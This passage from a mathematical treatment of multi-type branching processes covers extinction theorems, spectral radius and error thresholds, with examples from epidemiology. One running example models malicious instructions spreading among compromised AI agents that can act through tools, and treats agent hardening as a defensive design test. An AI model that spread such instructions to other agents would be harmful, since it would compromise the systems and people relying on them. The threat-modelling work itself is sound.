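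Further below the threshold, large chains depend more on uneven reproduction. According to *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions*, variation in transmission makes large outbreaks possible even when the reproduction number is below 1. At $m = 0.5$, the formula for $P(T = c)$ gives a line a 0.08% chance of reaching 20 members if offspring are Poisson and about a 1.2% chance if $k = 0.1$. Lines in the second process are about fifteen times as likely to reach that size, even though more of them end immediately and the mean total is 2 in both processes.

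### When a supercritical process dies out

A supercritical line that dies out behaves like a subcritical one. The probability that the founder has $j$ offspring and all their lines die out is $p_j q^j$, and the probability that the founder's line dies out is $q$. Given that the line dies out, the founder therefore has $j$ offspring with probability $p_j q^{j-1}$. The same holds for every later member, so the lines that die out form a Galton-Watson process with offspring generating function $f(qs)/q$ and mean number of offspring $f'(q)$. This mean is below 1 because the curve $f$ crosses the diagonal from above at $q$.

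With Poisson offspring and $m = 1.5$, the mean number of offspring in failed lines is $f'(q) = mq$, or about 0.63, and these lines have 2.7 members on average. With the same $m$ and $k = 0.1$, $f'(q)$ is 0.69 and failed lines average 3.3 members, even though 81% consist of the founder alone. Garcia-Millan and colleagues show that $f'(q)$ is close to $2 - m$ just above the threshold. A line with $m = 1.05$ that dies out is therefore much like one with $m = 0.95$. Both have about 20 members on average and a small chance of reaching 1,000.

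For Poisson offspring, failed lines from a process with mean 1.5 have exactly the same distribution as lines from a process with mean 0.63. If chains that kept growing never enter the records, the two processes cannot be distinguished, however many finished chains are recorded. This is one reason why Okada and Nishiura (2026), in *Computing the final epidemic size distributions of a multitype Galton-Watson process*, discuss whether estimates from chain sizes should take account of extinction. The processes can be distinguished by the share of introductions whose chains never end, which is zero for the process with mean 0.63 and 58% for the one with mean 1.5.

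## Several types: the reproduction matrix and its spectral radius

The results so far assume that every member draws its number of offspring from the same distribution. With several types, whether the process can last depends on the spectral radius of the reproduction matrix rather than on any single type's reproduction number.

### The process and its matrix

Suppose there are $d$ types. A member of type $i$ has a random number of offspring of each type, and different members reproduce independently. One member's counts may depend on each other, so a member that has many offspring of one type may tend to have few of another. The row vector $Z_n$ counts the members of each type in generation $n$. A single type can disappear and come back, so the process is extinct only once all $d$ counts are zero at the same time.

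Each type has a generating function in $d$ variables,

$$f_i(s_1, \dots, s_d) = \sum p_i(k_1, \dots, k_d)\, s_1^{k_1} \cdots s_d^{k_d},$$

where $p_i(k_1, \dots, k_d)$ is the probability that a type-$i$ member has $k_1$ offspring of type 1, $k_2$ of type 2, and so on. As with one type, $f_i(s)$ is the probability that all of a member's offspring fail, if each offspring of type $j$ fails independently with probability $s_j$. The vector $f = (f_1, \dots, f_d)$ collects these functions.

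The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the reproduction matrix $M$ is the mean number of type-$j$ offspring of one type-$i$ member. Some authors swap the rows and columns, and Morand uses both conventions in the same paper. The swap leaves the spectral radius unchanged but exchanges the roles of the two eigenvectors described below.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives a small example. It concerns malicious instructions that spread among AI agents, meaning language models that can act through software tools. Class N contains networked agents that can write messages or shared data. Class S contains more isolated agents that still take in some of what the N agents produce. Each entry is the mean number of agents that one compromised agent newly and lastingly compromises before somebody removes it:

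$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row shows that an N agent compromises, on average, 0.75 other N agents and 0.40 S agents. Matsuoka chose these values for illustration and states that they are not field estimates.

Mean population sizes follow from $M$ alone. If generation $n$ has $z_i$ members of each type $i$, they produce $\sum_i z_i m_{ij}$ members of type $j$ on average, which is the $j$-th entry of the row vector $zM$. Averaging over the possible populations gives $E[Z_{n+1}] = E[Z_n]\,M$, and so

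$$E[Z_n] = z_0 M^n,$$

where $z_0$ is the starting population. As with one type, this doesn't require members to reproduce independently.

One compromised N agent, $z_0 = (1, 0)$, leads to mean numbers of N and S agents of (0.75, 0.40), (0.78, 0.48) and (0.85, 0.53) in the next three generations. Of the 0.78 N agents in the second generation, 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 descend through another N agent and 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 through an S agent. Each entry of $M^n$ adds up the contributions of all routes of length $n$ from one type to another. The mean total grows from 1.15 to 1.26 to 1.38, even though an agent of either type compromises, on average, fewer than one other agent of its own type.

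### The extinction theorem

An eigenvalue of $M$ is a number $\lambda$ for which some non-zero vector $x$ satisfies $Mx = \lambda x$, so multiplying by $M$ only rescales $x$. The spectral radius $\rho(M)$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. For a matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the eigenvalues are the solutions of $(\lambda - a)(\lambda - d) = bc$. With Matsuoka's values, the eigenvalues are 1.092 and 0.108, so $\rho(M) = 1.092$.

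A matrix is irreducible if every type can eventually have descendants of every other type. Write $q_i$ for the extinction probability when the process starts from one member of type $i$. The theorem says that if $M$ is irreducible, and the process is not one in which every member has exactly one offspring, then

- if $\rho(M) \le 1$, every $q_i$ equals 1, so extinction is certain from any start;
- if $\rho(M) > 1$, every $q_i$ is below 1, so the process can survive from any start.

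In both cases the vector $q = (q_1, \dots, q_d)$ is the smallest non-negative solution of $q = f(q)$. Miermont (2018) notes in *Invariance principles for spatial multitype Galton-Watson trees* that each member of the excluded process has exactly one successor, and only the successor's type changes.

Morand traces the two-type model to Bartlett in 1946 and the general model to Kolmogorov and Dmitriev in 1947. He credits the theorem to two 1948 publications, one by Sevastyanov and the other by C. J. Everett and Stanislaw Ulam at Los Alamos. Everett and Ulam were thinking of neutrons, and they treated neutrons at different positions and speeds as different types. *Multiplicative Systems* (Everett and Ulam, 1948) is only three pages long, but they also wrote three long laboratory reports that year. *Analogies between Analogies* (Ulam, 1990) reprints those reports with their proofs.

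Everett and Ulam assumed that every entry of $M$ is positive. Morand's version requires only that some power of $M$ has all its entries positive, but this still excludes some simple irreducible processes. For example, if type 1 produces only type 2 and type 2 produces only type 1, descendants alternate between the types, so every power of $M$ contains zeros. Okada and Nishiura prove the result for all irreducible matrices, partly because processes in real applications don't always satisfy the stricter condition. If some type can never have descendants of another type, $M$ is reducible, and whether the process dies out can depend on the starting type.

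The theorem also requires a finite number of types. With infinitely many types, the ordinary spectral radius isn't available, and *Extinction probabilities of branching processes with countably infinitely many types* (2012) reports that no simple general criterion had replaced it. This would matter for a process whose members could keep turning into new types indefinitely.

### Why the threshold is at 1

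The proof relies on the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices without negative entries. If such a matrix is irreducible, $\rho$ is itself an eigenvalue, and it has an eigenvector $v$ whose entries are all positive. So $Mv = \rho v$, or written out for each type,

$$\sum_j m_{ij} v_j = \rho\, v_i.$$

If each member of type $j$ has weight $v_j$, then by the equation, the offspring of a member of any type together have, on average, $\rho$ times their parent's weight. The average total weight therefore changes from one generation to the next as the average size of a one-type process with reproduction number $\rho$ does. Starting from one member of type $i$, the total weight $W_n$ of generation $n$ has mean $\rho^n v_i$.

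If $\rho$ is at most 1, the mean weight never exceeds its starting value $v_i$. Okada and Nishiura show that, as with one type, with probability 1 the population either dies out or grows without limit. Extinction is therefore certain, because any positive chance of growth without limit would push the mean weight above $v_i$, just as it would push the mean size above 1 in the critical one-type process.

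For $\rho$ above 1 the argument goes through the generating functions. Let $x_n$ be the vector of probabilities that generation $n$ is empty, one for each starting type. The one-type argument carries over entry by entry: $x_n = f(x_{n-1})$ with $x_0 = 0$, and the $x_n$ rise to $q$, the smallest non-negative solution of $q = f(q)$. (Everett and Ulam called it the "death fixed point".)

To show that $q$ is below 1, take a point slightly inside the corner $(1, \dots, 1)$, namely $s = 1 - \varepsilon v$ with $\varepsilon$ small and positive. To first order,

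$$f(1 - \varepsilon v) \approx 1 - \varepsilon M v = 1 - \varepsilon \rho v.$$

Because $\rho$ is above 1 and every $v_i$ is positive, $f(s)$ is smaller than $s$ in every entry. The sequence starts at 0, below $s$, and each application of $f$ keeps it below $s$. So $q \le 1 - \varepsilon v$, and each $q_i$ is below 1. With one type, $f(s) < s$ means that the curve lies below the diagonal just before the top right corner.

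By the same argument, the starting type doesn't affect whether survival is possible. Survival has a positive chance from type $i$ if $v_i$ is positive, and irreducibility makes every $v_i$ positive. Any type can eventually have descendants of any other type, so if one type can found a lasting line, all of them can.

Everett and Ulam also proved that a supercritical process has only two fixed points with all entries between 0 and 1, $q$ and the vector of ones. A numerical solution of $s = f(s)$ in that range is therefore $q$ if any entry is below 1. They also showed that applying $f$ repeatedly leads to $q$ from any starting point in that range except the vector of ones, so the initial guess need not be close to $q$.

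### The long-run mix and the value of a starting member

The weights $v$ have a direct interpretation, and so does a second vector $u$, which satisfies $uM = \rho u$ with $u$ written as a row. If the population has the proportions in $u$, the next generation has the same proportions on average and is $\rho$ times as large. Scale $u$ so that its entries add up to 1. As long as $\rho$ is strictly larger than the absolute value of every other eigenvalue, then for large $n$ the mean number of type-$j$ members descended from one type-$i$ member is

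$$(M^n)_{ij} \approx \rho^n\, \frac{v_i\, u_j}{u_1 v_1 + \dots + u_d v_d}.$$

The starting type appears only in $v_i$ and the type of the descendants only in $u_j$. So the population tends towards the mix $u$ whatever type it started from, and $v_i$ measures how much a founder of type $i$ adds to all later generations.

For Matsuoka's matrix, $u$ is 62% N and 38% S. The entries of $v$ have the ratio 1 to 0.856, so an S founder leads to about 14% fewer descendants than an N founder in every late generation. After ten generations, the mean total is 2.56 from one N agent and 2.19 from one S agent. The approximation becomes accurate quickly here because the second eigenvalue is only 0.108. By the third generation, N agents make up 61.7% of the mean population from an N founder and 61.6% from an S founder.

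The two vectors can differ greatly. A type may make up most of the population while each of its members contributes little to later growth, for example if many of them have no offspring. The long-run mix of types is therefore a poor guide to which founders are most dangerous.

These statements are about means, but Everett and Ulam also proved a "ratio theorem" about individual runs. If a supercritical process is still alive in a late generation, the proportions of types in that generation will almost certainly be close to those in $u$. Conversely, *Galton-Watson and branching process representations of the normalized Perron-Frobenius eigenvector* (2018) expresses a matrix's leading eigenvector through a branching process that has this matrix as its table of means.

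Near the threshold, $v$ also determines how the chance of survival depends on the founder. Miermont gives the critical case, where $\rho = 1$. For a process with finite variances, and with $v$ scaled so that $u_1v_1 + \dots + u_dv_d = 1$, the chance of reaching generation $n$ from one member of type $i$ is approximately

$$\frac{2 v_i}{\sigma^2 n}.$$

This is Kolmogorov's estimate with the extra factor $v_i$. Here $\sigma^2$ combines the variability of all types, weighted by $u$ and $v$. The survival probability falls as $1/n$ for every founder type, and the type affects only the constant factor $v_i$.

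If the types alternate strictly, the mix of types doesn't settle down over the generations. A population that starts with only type 1 consists entirely of type 2 in odd generations and type 1 in even ones. The extinction theorem and the weights $v$ still apply.

### When two classes sustain each other

In Matsuoka's example, neither class could sustain the process alone. The reproduction number would be 0.75 if the instructions spread only among N agents, and 0.45 if they spread only among S agents. The spectral radius exceeds 1 because N agents also compromise S agents, which compromise N agents in turn.

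Matsuoka gives an exact test for a matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ when $a$ and $d$ are both below 1. The larger solution of $(\lambda - a)(\lambda - d) - bc = 0$ is $\rho$. The left-hand side is a parabola in $\lambda$ that opens upwards and has its lowest point at $(a+d)/2$, which is below 1. So the larger solution is above 1 exactly when the parabola is negative at $\lambda = 1$, which means

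$$bc > (1-a)(1-d).$$

In the example, $bc$ is 0.22 and $(1-a)(1-d)$ is 0.1375. If the matrix is irreducible and $a$ or $d$ is at least 1, the test is unnecessary because $\rho$ must exceed 1. In the equation $\rho v_i = \sum_j m_{ij}v_j$, the terms other than $m_{ii}v_i$ have a positive sum, so $\rho$ is larger than every diagonal entry.

Dividing the inequality by its right-hand side turns it into a statement about going round the loop once. Counting only spread within the class, one compromised N agent starts a chain of $1/(1-a)$, or 4, N agents on average, including itself. Between them they compromise $4b$, or 1.6, S agents. Each of those starts a chain of $1/(1-d)$, or about 1.8, S agents, which compromise $c/(1-d)$, or 1.0, N agents between them. A full trip round the loop therefore multiplies the number of N agents by 1.6, and the process is supercritical because this is above 1. (The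 growth per generation is only 1.092, since a trip usually takes several generations.)

Matsuoka calls this inequality, rather than the particular values, the "transferable design test". The inequality predates Matsuoka's application. Everett and Ulam list nine equivalent conditions for supercriticality, one of which concerns determinants of parts of $M - I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For two types with $a$ and $d$ below 1, that condition reduces to the same inequality. Matsuoka also gives a matrix for a better-protected system, with rows (0.35, 0.08) and (0.10, 0.12). For this matrix, $bc$ is 0.008, far below $(1-a)(1-d) = 0.572$, and $\rho$ is 0.381.

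The matrix of means settles whether survival is possible but not how likely it is. That requires the offspring distributions, which Matsuoka doesn't specify. A natural choice is the multi-type Poisson process, which *Gelation in Vector Multiplicative Coalescence and Extinction in Multi-Type Poisson Branching Processes* (2024) treats in general. If the numbers of offspring of different types are independent Poisson variables, the equations for the extinction probabilities are

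$$q_N = e^{-0.75(1-q_N) - 0.40(1-q_S)}, \qquad q_S = e^{-0.55(1-q_N) - 0.45(1-q_S)}.$$

Iterating from zero gives extinction probabilities of 0.317 and 0.368 in the first generation and 0.465 and 0.517 in the second. The limits are $q_N = 0.828$ and $q_S = 0.850$. Matsuoka correctly describes early spread as self-sustaining in expectation, but about five in six single introductions would die out. The survival probabilities are 0.172 and 0.150, and their ratio of 0.87 is close to the 0.856 expected from $v$ near the threshold.

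With several founders, the extinction probabilities multiply. The probability that three N agents and two S agents all fail to start lasting spread is $0.828^3 \times 0.850^2$, or about 0.41. As in the one-type case, the lines that die out behave like a subcritical process. Okada and Nishiura prove this for irreducible processes in general. In this example, the spectral radius for the failed lines is 0.91.

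Uneven reproduction lowers the chance of survival here too. Suppose that the agents in each class differ in how much they spread the instructions, with a dispersion parameter of $k = 0.1$ and the same matrix $M$. The equations then have the form

$$q_i = \left(1 + \frac1k \sum_j m_{ij}(1 - q_j)\right)^{-k},$$

and the chances of survival fall to 1.7% from an N founder and 1.4% from an S founder. The spectral radius is still 1.092. Anyone who has only the matrix can't distinguish this process from the Poisson one, in which survival is about ten times as likely.

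The extinction probability can depend more on the starting type than it does in this example. Okada and Nishiura calculate extinction probabilities for several two-type processes with a reproduction number of 1.25. In one of them, with $k = 1$, the probability is 0.96 starting from one type and 0.79 from the other. With $k = 0.1$ and the other settings unchanged, the values are 0.99 and 0.96. They also show, for distributions of this form, that raising any entry of $M$ lowers the extinction probability from every starting type. A change in how type 2 reproduces affects a line that begins with type 1, because that line will contain type 2 members if it lasts.

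### Why averages mislead

The average number of offspring over the types can be above 1 when the process is certain to die out, or below 1 when it can persist, so an analyst without the full matrix can't rely on comparing that average with 1.

If the matrix has rows (0, 4) and (0.2, 0), type 1 has four offspring on average, all of type 2, and type 2 has 0.2 on average, all of type 1. Two generations multiply the mean population by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so $\rho$ is $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89. Extinction is therefore certain, even though the average over the two types is 2.1, which looks strongly supercritical. From 100 members of type 1, the mean sizes of the next four generations are 400, 80, 320 and 64, so growth in the first generation doesn't show that the population will persist.

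Weighting the members by $v$ corrects this misleading impression. For this matrix, a type 2 member has 0.224 times the weight of a type 1 member. The total weight therefore falls from 100 to 89 when there are 400 members of type 2, then to 80, 72 and 64.

In the matrix with rows (1.5, 0) and (0, 0.1), type 1 is supercritical by itself, even though the average is only 0.8. With Poisson offspring, it survives with probability 0.58. This matrix is reducible, so the theorem doesn't apply to it as a whole, and a line that begins with type 2 must die out. An irreducible matrix can also be supercritical with an average below 1. Replacing both zeros with 0.01 makes the matrix irreducible and leaves $\rho$ barely above 1.5, while the average is 0.81. Survival is then possible from either type, but its probability from type 2 is only about 0.6%.

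Both averages give the two types equal weight, and nothing in the process justifies that. There is a correct weighting. Write $r_i$ for the sum of row $i$, the mean number of offspring of all types that a type-$i$ member has. Adding up the entries on both sides of $uM = \rho u$, with the entries of $u$ summing to 1, gives

$$\rho = u_1 r_1 + u_2 r_2 + \dots + u_d r_d.$$

So $\rho$ is the average number of offspring per member when the types have the weights in $u$. In the example with rows (0, 4) and (0.2, 0), those weights are 18% and 82%, and the average is 0.89, which equals $\rho$. A pooled average over real members is therefore reliable if the process has run long enough to reach its long-run mix of types. A sample from its first generations, or from the population of possible hosts, may have quite different proportions. This is why the invented example with 90 unproductive and 10 productive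 members had a pooled reproduction number of 0.285 and still grew.

A weighted average lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers it averages, so

$$\min_i r_i \;\le\; \rho(M) \;\le\; \max_i r_i.$$

If every type has fewer than one offspring on average, counting offspring of all types, extinction is certain however the types are connected. If $M$ is irreducible and every type has more than one, the process can survive whichever type it starts with. These bounds use only the average total for each type, not how that total is divided among types.

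Matsuoka's row sums are 1.15 and 1.00. Since $u$ gives both classes a positive weight, $\rho$ lies strictly between these sums, which is enough to show that the process is supercritical. In this example, the average number of total offspring would be at least 1 for any mix of the two classes, although Matsuoka recommends the matrix because it reveals feedback that an average over the whole fleet of agents hides. Counting only offspring within each class would be a mistake here, because it gives 0.75 and 0.45, both below 1.

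When the row sums lie on both sides of 1, powers of the matrix give tighter bounds. The eigenvalues of $M^n$ are the $n$-th powers of those of $M$, so $\rho$ also lies between the $n$-th roots of the smallest and largest row sums of $M^n$. For Matsuoka's matrix, taking $n = 2$ narrows the range from 1.00–1.15 to 1.04–1.12. For the matrix with rows (0, 4) and (0.2, 0), both row sums of $M^2$ are 0.8, so $\rho$ is exactly $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$. If $M$ is irreducible, both bounds converge to $\rho$ as $n$ grows. For the matrix with rows (1.5, 0) and (0, 0.1), which is reducible, they stay at 0.1 and 1.5 for every $n$ because neither type produces the other.

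## When types do not all lead back to one another

By the extinction theorem for irreducible matrices, survival is either possible from every starting type or impossible from all of them. The theorem doesn't cover processes with one-way changes. For example, a pathogen may adapt to a new host and never change back, and a miscopied message rarely returns to its original form. The reproduction matrix is then reducible, and whether survival is possible can depend on the starting type.

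### Sorting types into classes

Type $i$ leads to type $j$ if a type-$i$ member can have a type-$j$ descendant, which means some power of $M$ has a positive entry in row $i$ and column $j$. Two types belong to the same class if each leads to the other. A type that shares this relation with no other type forms a class by itself, even if it never produces its own type.

If one class leads to another, the second can't lead back, or the two would be a single class. So we can list the classes in an order where members produce only their own class and later ones. With the types in this order, $M$ has square blocks along its diagonal and only zeros below them. Each block $M_k$ is the reproduction matrix of one class. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are those of its diagonal blocks taken together, and therefore

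$$\rho(M) = \max_k \rho(M_k).$$

The entries of $M$ that connect different classes do not affect $\rho(M)$. If $\rho(M)$ is above 1, some class can sustain itself, but a given founder may never have descendants in that class.

Survival from type $i$ is possible if $i$ belongs to, or leads to, a class with spectral radius above 1. With one exception, it is otherwise impossible. Hautphenne, Latouche and Nguyen prove a version of this in *Extinction probabilities of branching processes with countably infinitely many types*. A founder that leads to a supercritical class has some chance of a descendant there, and that descendant has some chance of starting a line that never dies out. If the founder neither belongs to nor leads to such a class, its own class dies out after producing finitely many members of later classes. Their lines die out in the same way, and since there are finitely many classes,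 the whole process eventually dies out.

The exception is a class in which each member has exactly one offspring within the class. Its spectral radius is 1, but it never dies out. Suppose that each A has exactly one A offspring and an average of 0.5 B offspring, while each B has an average of 0.5 B offspring. A might be a web page that stays up and keeps attracting readers. A population that starts with one A always has one A, and its number of Bs fluctuates around an average of 1, so it neither dies out nor grows without limit.

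Two critical classes in sequence also behave differently from a single critical class. Suppose an A has on average one A and 0.1 B offspring, and a B has on average one B offspring, all with Poisson distributions. Extinction is certain from either type. But the mean number of Bs descended from one A rises by 0.1 every generation, and the chance that a line from an A survives to generation $n$ falls like $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$. About 7% of lines from an A reach generation 100, compared with 2% of lines from a B.

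### A shortcut through loops

Finding the spectral radius of every class can be laborious when there are many types. Maitra (2026), in *Multipartite random graphs with given degrees*, proposes a shortcut. The paper concerns random networks whose nodes fall into groups, with given numbers of links within and between groups. Exploring such a network outwards from a random node resembles a multi-type branching process at first. Whether the network has a giant component, containing a sizeable share of all nodes, depends on whether the process can survive. Some groups may have almost no links between them, so Maitra doesn't assume irreducibility.

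A simple loop is a sequence of types that returns to its first type without repeating any other. Maitra multiplies the mean offspring numbers along each simple loop and claims that the process can survive if and only if its starting type leads to a simple loop whose product is above 1.

The "if" half is correct. For a loop from X to Y and back to X, the X members that descend from an initial X member by repeating exactly these steps form a one-type Galton-Watson process whose reproduction number is the product for the loop. If that number is above 1, this smaller process can survive, and so can the full process that contains it. Even with hundreds of types, one such loop that the starting type can reach is enough to show that survival is possible.

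The "only if" half is false, because survival can be possible even when the product around every simple loop is below 1. Matsuoka's matrix for compromised AI agents has rows (0.75, 0.40) and (0.55, 0.45), so the products for its three simple loops are 0.75, 0.45 and 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. Its $\rho$ is nevertheless 1.092, so survival is possible.

The proof relies on the false assumption that a surviving process must contain one fixed sequence of types along which descendants survive with positive probability. Suppose there are two types, and each individual has on average 0.6 offspring of each type. The mean number of descendants along any given sequence is multiplied by 0.6 each generation, so they die out with probability 1. But the number of possible sequences doubles each generation, so the mean population grows by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Every run that survives contains an infinite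 sequence of types along which descendants survive, but that sequence varies from run to run.

The fix is to add up all the ways of returning to a type. In Matsuoka's example, one N agent leads on average to 0.75 other N agents directly and 0.40 through chains of S agents. The sum is 1.15, which is above 1, so this method correctly shows that the process can persist. For two types, this test is equivalent to $bc > (1-a)(1-d)$.

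We can still use simple loops to prove extinction if we apply a stricter test. Suppose a class has $d$ types and no loop in it has a geometric mean above $1/d$ per step. We can then choose positive weights $v_i$ such that $m_{ij}v_j \le v_i/d$ for every pair of types. On average, the total weight of a member's offspring is at most the member's own weight, so $\rho$ is at most 1. In the example with 0.6 everywhere, the loops exceed the limit of 1/2.

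### Escape before extinction

Suppose that type A has 0.9 offspring on average, and each of them is type B with probability 0.01. Type B has 1.5 offspring on average, all of type B. The matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.891 & 0.009 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $\rho(M)$ is 1.5. It would still be 1.5 if the change from A to B happened once in a million births, so $\rho$ can't tell us how likely a line from A is to last.

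The expected number of B founders, meaning B members with an A parent, gives a better answer. The As alone form a one-type process with reproduction number 0.891, so a line from one A contains $1/(1-0.891)$, or about 9.2, of them on average. Each has 0.009 B offspring on average. The expected number of B founders is therefore

$$\frac{0.009}{1-0.891} = \frac{0.009}{0.109} \approx 0.083.$$

The line can last only if at least one B founder starts a lasting line, and the probability of that is at most the expected number of B founders whose lines last. With Poisson offspring, a line from one B survives with probability 0.58, so a line from one A survives with probability at most 0.083 × 0.58, or about 5%. This bound holds however unevenly the As reproduce, but it falls to 0.6% if the Bs reproduce very unevenly, with a dispersion parameter of 0.1.

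Solving the extinction equations with Poisson offspring for both types gives 4.0%. An analyst whose records contain no type B, perhaps because a test of AI agents was short, would estimate a reproduction number near 0.9 and conclude that extinction was certain.

The chance of escape depends strongly on A's reproduction number, even though A is subcritical throughout:

| Mean offspring of A | Expected B founders | Upper bound on survival | Survival with Poisson offspring |
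|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.083 | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 29% | 8.7% |

The bound is poor at 0.99 because most of the B founders come from a few very large chains. A chain with ten B founders counts ten times in the expected number of founders, but its survival counts only once.

Antia, Regoes and colleagues (2003), in *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases*, studied this kind of escape in animal pathogens that infect people. A change in the environment or in human behaviour may raise a pathogen's reproduction number but leave it below 1. Chains of infection then become longer, and each extra case gives the pathogen another chance to adapt. Antia and colleagues conclude that the probability that the pathogen reaches a reproduction number above 1 and a new disease then emerges "can increase markedly".

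Two later papers build on this model and spell out its assumptions. *Insights into the Evolution and Emergence of a Novel Infectious Disease* gives each strain in a sequence its own reproduction number, and each step to the next strain its own mutation probability. The reproduction number is well below 1 for the first strain and above 1 for the last. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* adds the assumptions that the host population is large enough to ignore depletion, and that a new introduction from animals follows each extinction. It also replaces generations with continuous time to study how long an outbreak takes.

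Intermediate strains matter because the expected numbers of founders at each step multiply. Suppose A must first turn into an intermediate strain, which also averages 0.9 offspring and has a 0.01 chance of change, before B can appear. The expected number of B founders is then 0.083 squared, or about 0.007, and the bound on survival falls from 4.8% to 0.4%. If the intermediate strain averages only 0.5 offspring, the bound is about 0.05%.

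Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, allow any arrangement of steps between strains and model the contact network separately from how easily the pathogen spreads along it. They find that the riskiest contact pattern and the riskiest route of adaptation both depend on the first strain's transmissibility. For the contact pattern, a plausible reason is that well-connected people raise the reproduction number, because they catch the infection more easily and pass it to more people, but also make the number of infections per case more variable, which lowers the pathogen's chance of survival for a given mean number.

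According to *A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution*, escape is also possible for weakly transmissible live vaccines, such as the oral polio vaccine, which are designed to have a reproduction number below 1 but can evolve to spread more easily. The paper applies the same reasoning to established pathogens whose reproduction number has been pushed below 1 by vaccination or drugs. These pathogens start their decline from many infected hosts, so there are more chances for a line to escape. In the example above, one A has a 4.0% chance of a lasting line, but if 100 As are alive when control measures bring their mean down to 0.9, the chance that at least one line escapes is 98%.

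### Copying errors

Although a rare change can rescue a declining line, copying errors can end one that would otherwise grow. Suppose a correct member has $R$ offspring on average, each a correct copy with probability $Q$, and faulty copies never give rise to correct ones. The correct members then form a class with reproduction number $RQ$, which can last only if $RQ$ is above 1 or every correct member has exactly one correct offspring.

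If copying has to get $L$ sites right and succeeds at each independently with probability $p$, then $Q = p^L$ and the threshold is

$$p^L R = 1.$$

In *Virus Replication as a Phenotypic Version of Polynucleotide Evolution* (2012), Antoneli, Bosco and colleagues trace this "stochastic error threshold" to a 1985 paper by Demetrius, Schuster and Sigmund on branching processes and the evolution of RNA-like molecules. They note that it is also the condition for lethal mutagenesis, in which a virus dies out because its mutation rate is too high.

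With $R = 1.5$ and one error per thousand sites, a lineage of correct copies can last only if the sequence has at most 405 sites. At 500 sites, $RQ$ is 0.91, so the lineage is certain to die out. Doubling $R$ to 3 raises the limit to about 1,100 sites, while cutting the error rate tenfold raises it to about 4,050. Accuracy matters more because the limit grows with the logarithm of $R$ but is almost inversely proportional to the error rate.

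The older, deterministic error threshold comes from Manfred Eigen's theory of molecular evolution. It compares the rate at which the best sequence produces correct copies of itself with the average productivity of all other sequences. It therefore concerns the correct copies' share of the population, while the stochastic threshold concerns whether they die out.

The correct copies' long-run share of the mean population does not determine whether they can persist. Suppose $R$ is 3, $Q$ is 0.6, and faulty copies have two faulty offspring on average. Correct copies have a reproduction number of 1.8, so they can last for ever. But faulty copies multiply faster, so if the population starts from one correct member, the correct share of the mean population falls to about 8% after ten generations and 0.09% after fifty. If instead $R$ is 1.2, $Q$ is 0.75, and faulty copies have 0.5 faulty offspring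 on average, the correct share settles at 57%, but correct copies have a reproduction number of 0.9 and the whole population dies out.

If faulty copies can sustain themselves, the process can continue after the last correct copy has gone. An observer who tracks only the original version would then record an extinction while the process was still spreading. Occasional back-mutation lets correct copies reappear, which makes the matrix irreducible. If back-mutation is rare enough, $\rho$ hardly changes and the share of correct copies stays small.

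### Unlimited types

So far the list of types has been finite. Suppose instead that there is a type for every whole number, and each type-$n$ member has exactly two offspring, both of type $n+1$. Every type disappears after one generation, but the population doubles each generation. Keeping only the first $k$ types gives a matrix whose only nonzero entries are just above the diagonal. Its spectral radius is 0 for every $k$, so no finite part of the full matrix shows the growth.

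Hautphenne and colleagues therefore define two kinds of extinction. Global extinction means that the whole population dies out, as in the rest of the theory. Partial extinction means that each type eventually disappears, even if the population as a whole survives. With finitely many types, the two are the same event. With infinitely many, global extinction still implies partial extinction, but in the doubling example partial extinction is certain even though global extinction is impossible.

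For an irreducible infinite matrix, the replacement for the spectral radius is the convergence norm,

$$\nu = \lim_{n\to\infty} \big((M^n)_{ij}\big)^{1/n},$$

taken along the generations in which type $j$ can appear if the types alternate. It is the long-run growth factor of the mean number of members of one fixed type, and it doesn't depend on $i$ or $j$. For a finite matrix, $\nu$ equals $\rho$. Hautphenne and colleagues show that partial extinction is certain exactly when $\nu$ is at most 1. If $M$ is reducible, the limit of the spectral radii of its finite parts takes the place of $\nu$.

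Neither quantity determines whether global extinction is certain. Hautphenne and colleagues study a process in which each type-$i$ member has on average 0.04 offspring of type $i-1$, 0.5 of type $i$ and 0.5 of type $i+1$ (type 1 has no lower type to produce). They compare it with a process in which the averages for types $i-1$ and $i+1$ are swapped, so that descendants drift downwards. In both, $\nu$ is 0.78 and every type above the first has 1.04 offspring in total on average. When types drift upwards, their calculations and a simulation indicate that the population can grow without limit while each type appears and eventually disappears. When types drift downwards, global extinction is certain because descendants end up near type 1, which has only 0.54 offspring on average.

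Even in the downward case, the mean population can grow by 2% per generation forever if the founder's type is random and high types are likely enough. This is because lines from high types grow for a long time before they drift down. With finitely many types and certain extinction, the mean grows at most like a power of $n$, as in the example with two critical classes.

The equation $s = f(s)$ also becomes harder to use, because finding a solution below 1 no longer identifies the global extinction probabilities. In the doubling example, the equation is $s_n = s_{n+1}^2$, so any $s_1$ between 0 and 1 gives a solution in which each later entry is the square root of the one before. The global extinction probabilities are still the smallest solution, which here is all zeros.

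The 2012 paper states that an irreducible process has at most two solutions even with infinitely many types, and concludes from this that partial and global extinction are equally likely whenever partial extinction isn't certain. André and Duchamps (2026), in *Sharp L log L condition for supercritical Galton–Watson processes with countable types*, report a 2024 proof that there are infinitely many solutions. They also disprove the 2012 paper's conclusion with an irreducible example in which some surviving runs keep their types while others lose every type.

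To calculate extinction probabilities, Hautphenne and colleagues keep the first $k$ types and treat all later ones in one of two ways. If later types are sterile, the results fall towards the probabilities of partial extinction as $k$ grows. If a single birth of a later type counts as survival, the results rise towards the probabilities of global extinction. In the doubling example, the sterile version gives an extinction probability of 1 for every $k$, while the other version gives the correct value, 0. Leaving unfamiliar types out of the matrix amounts to treating them as sterile, so it can make a growing process look certain to die out.

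## Building the matrix, and deciding which type to act on

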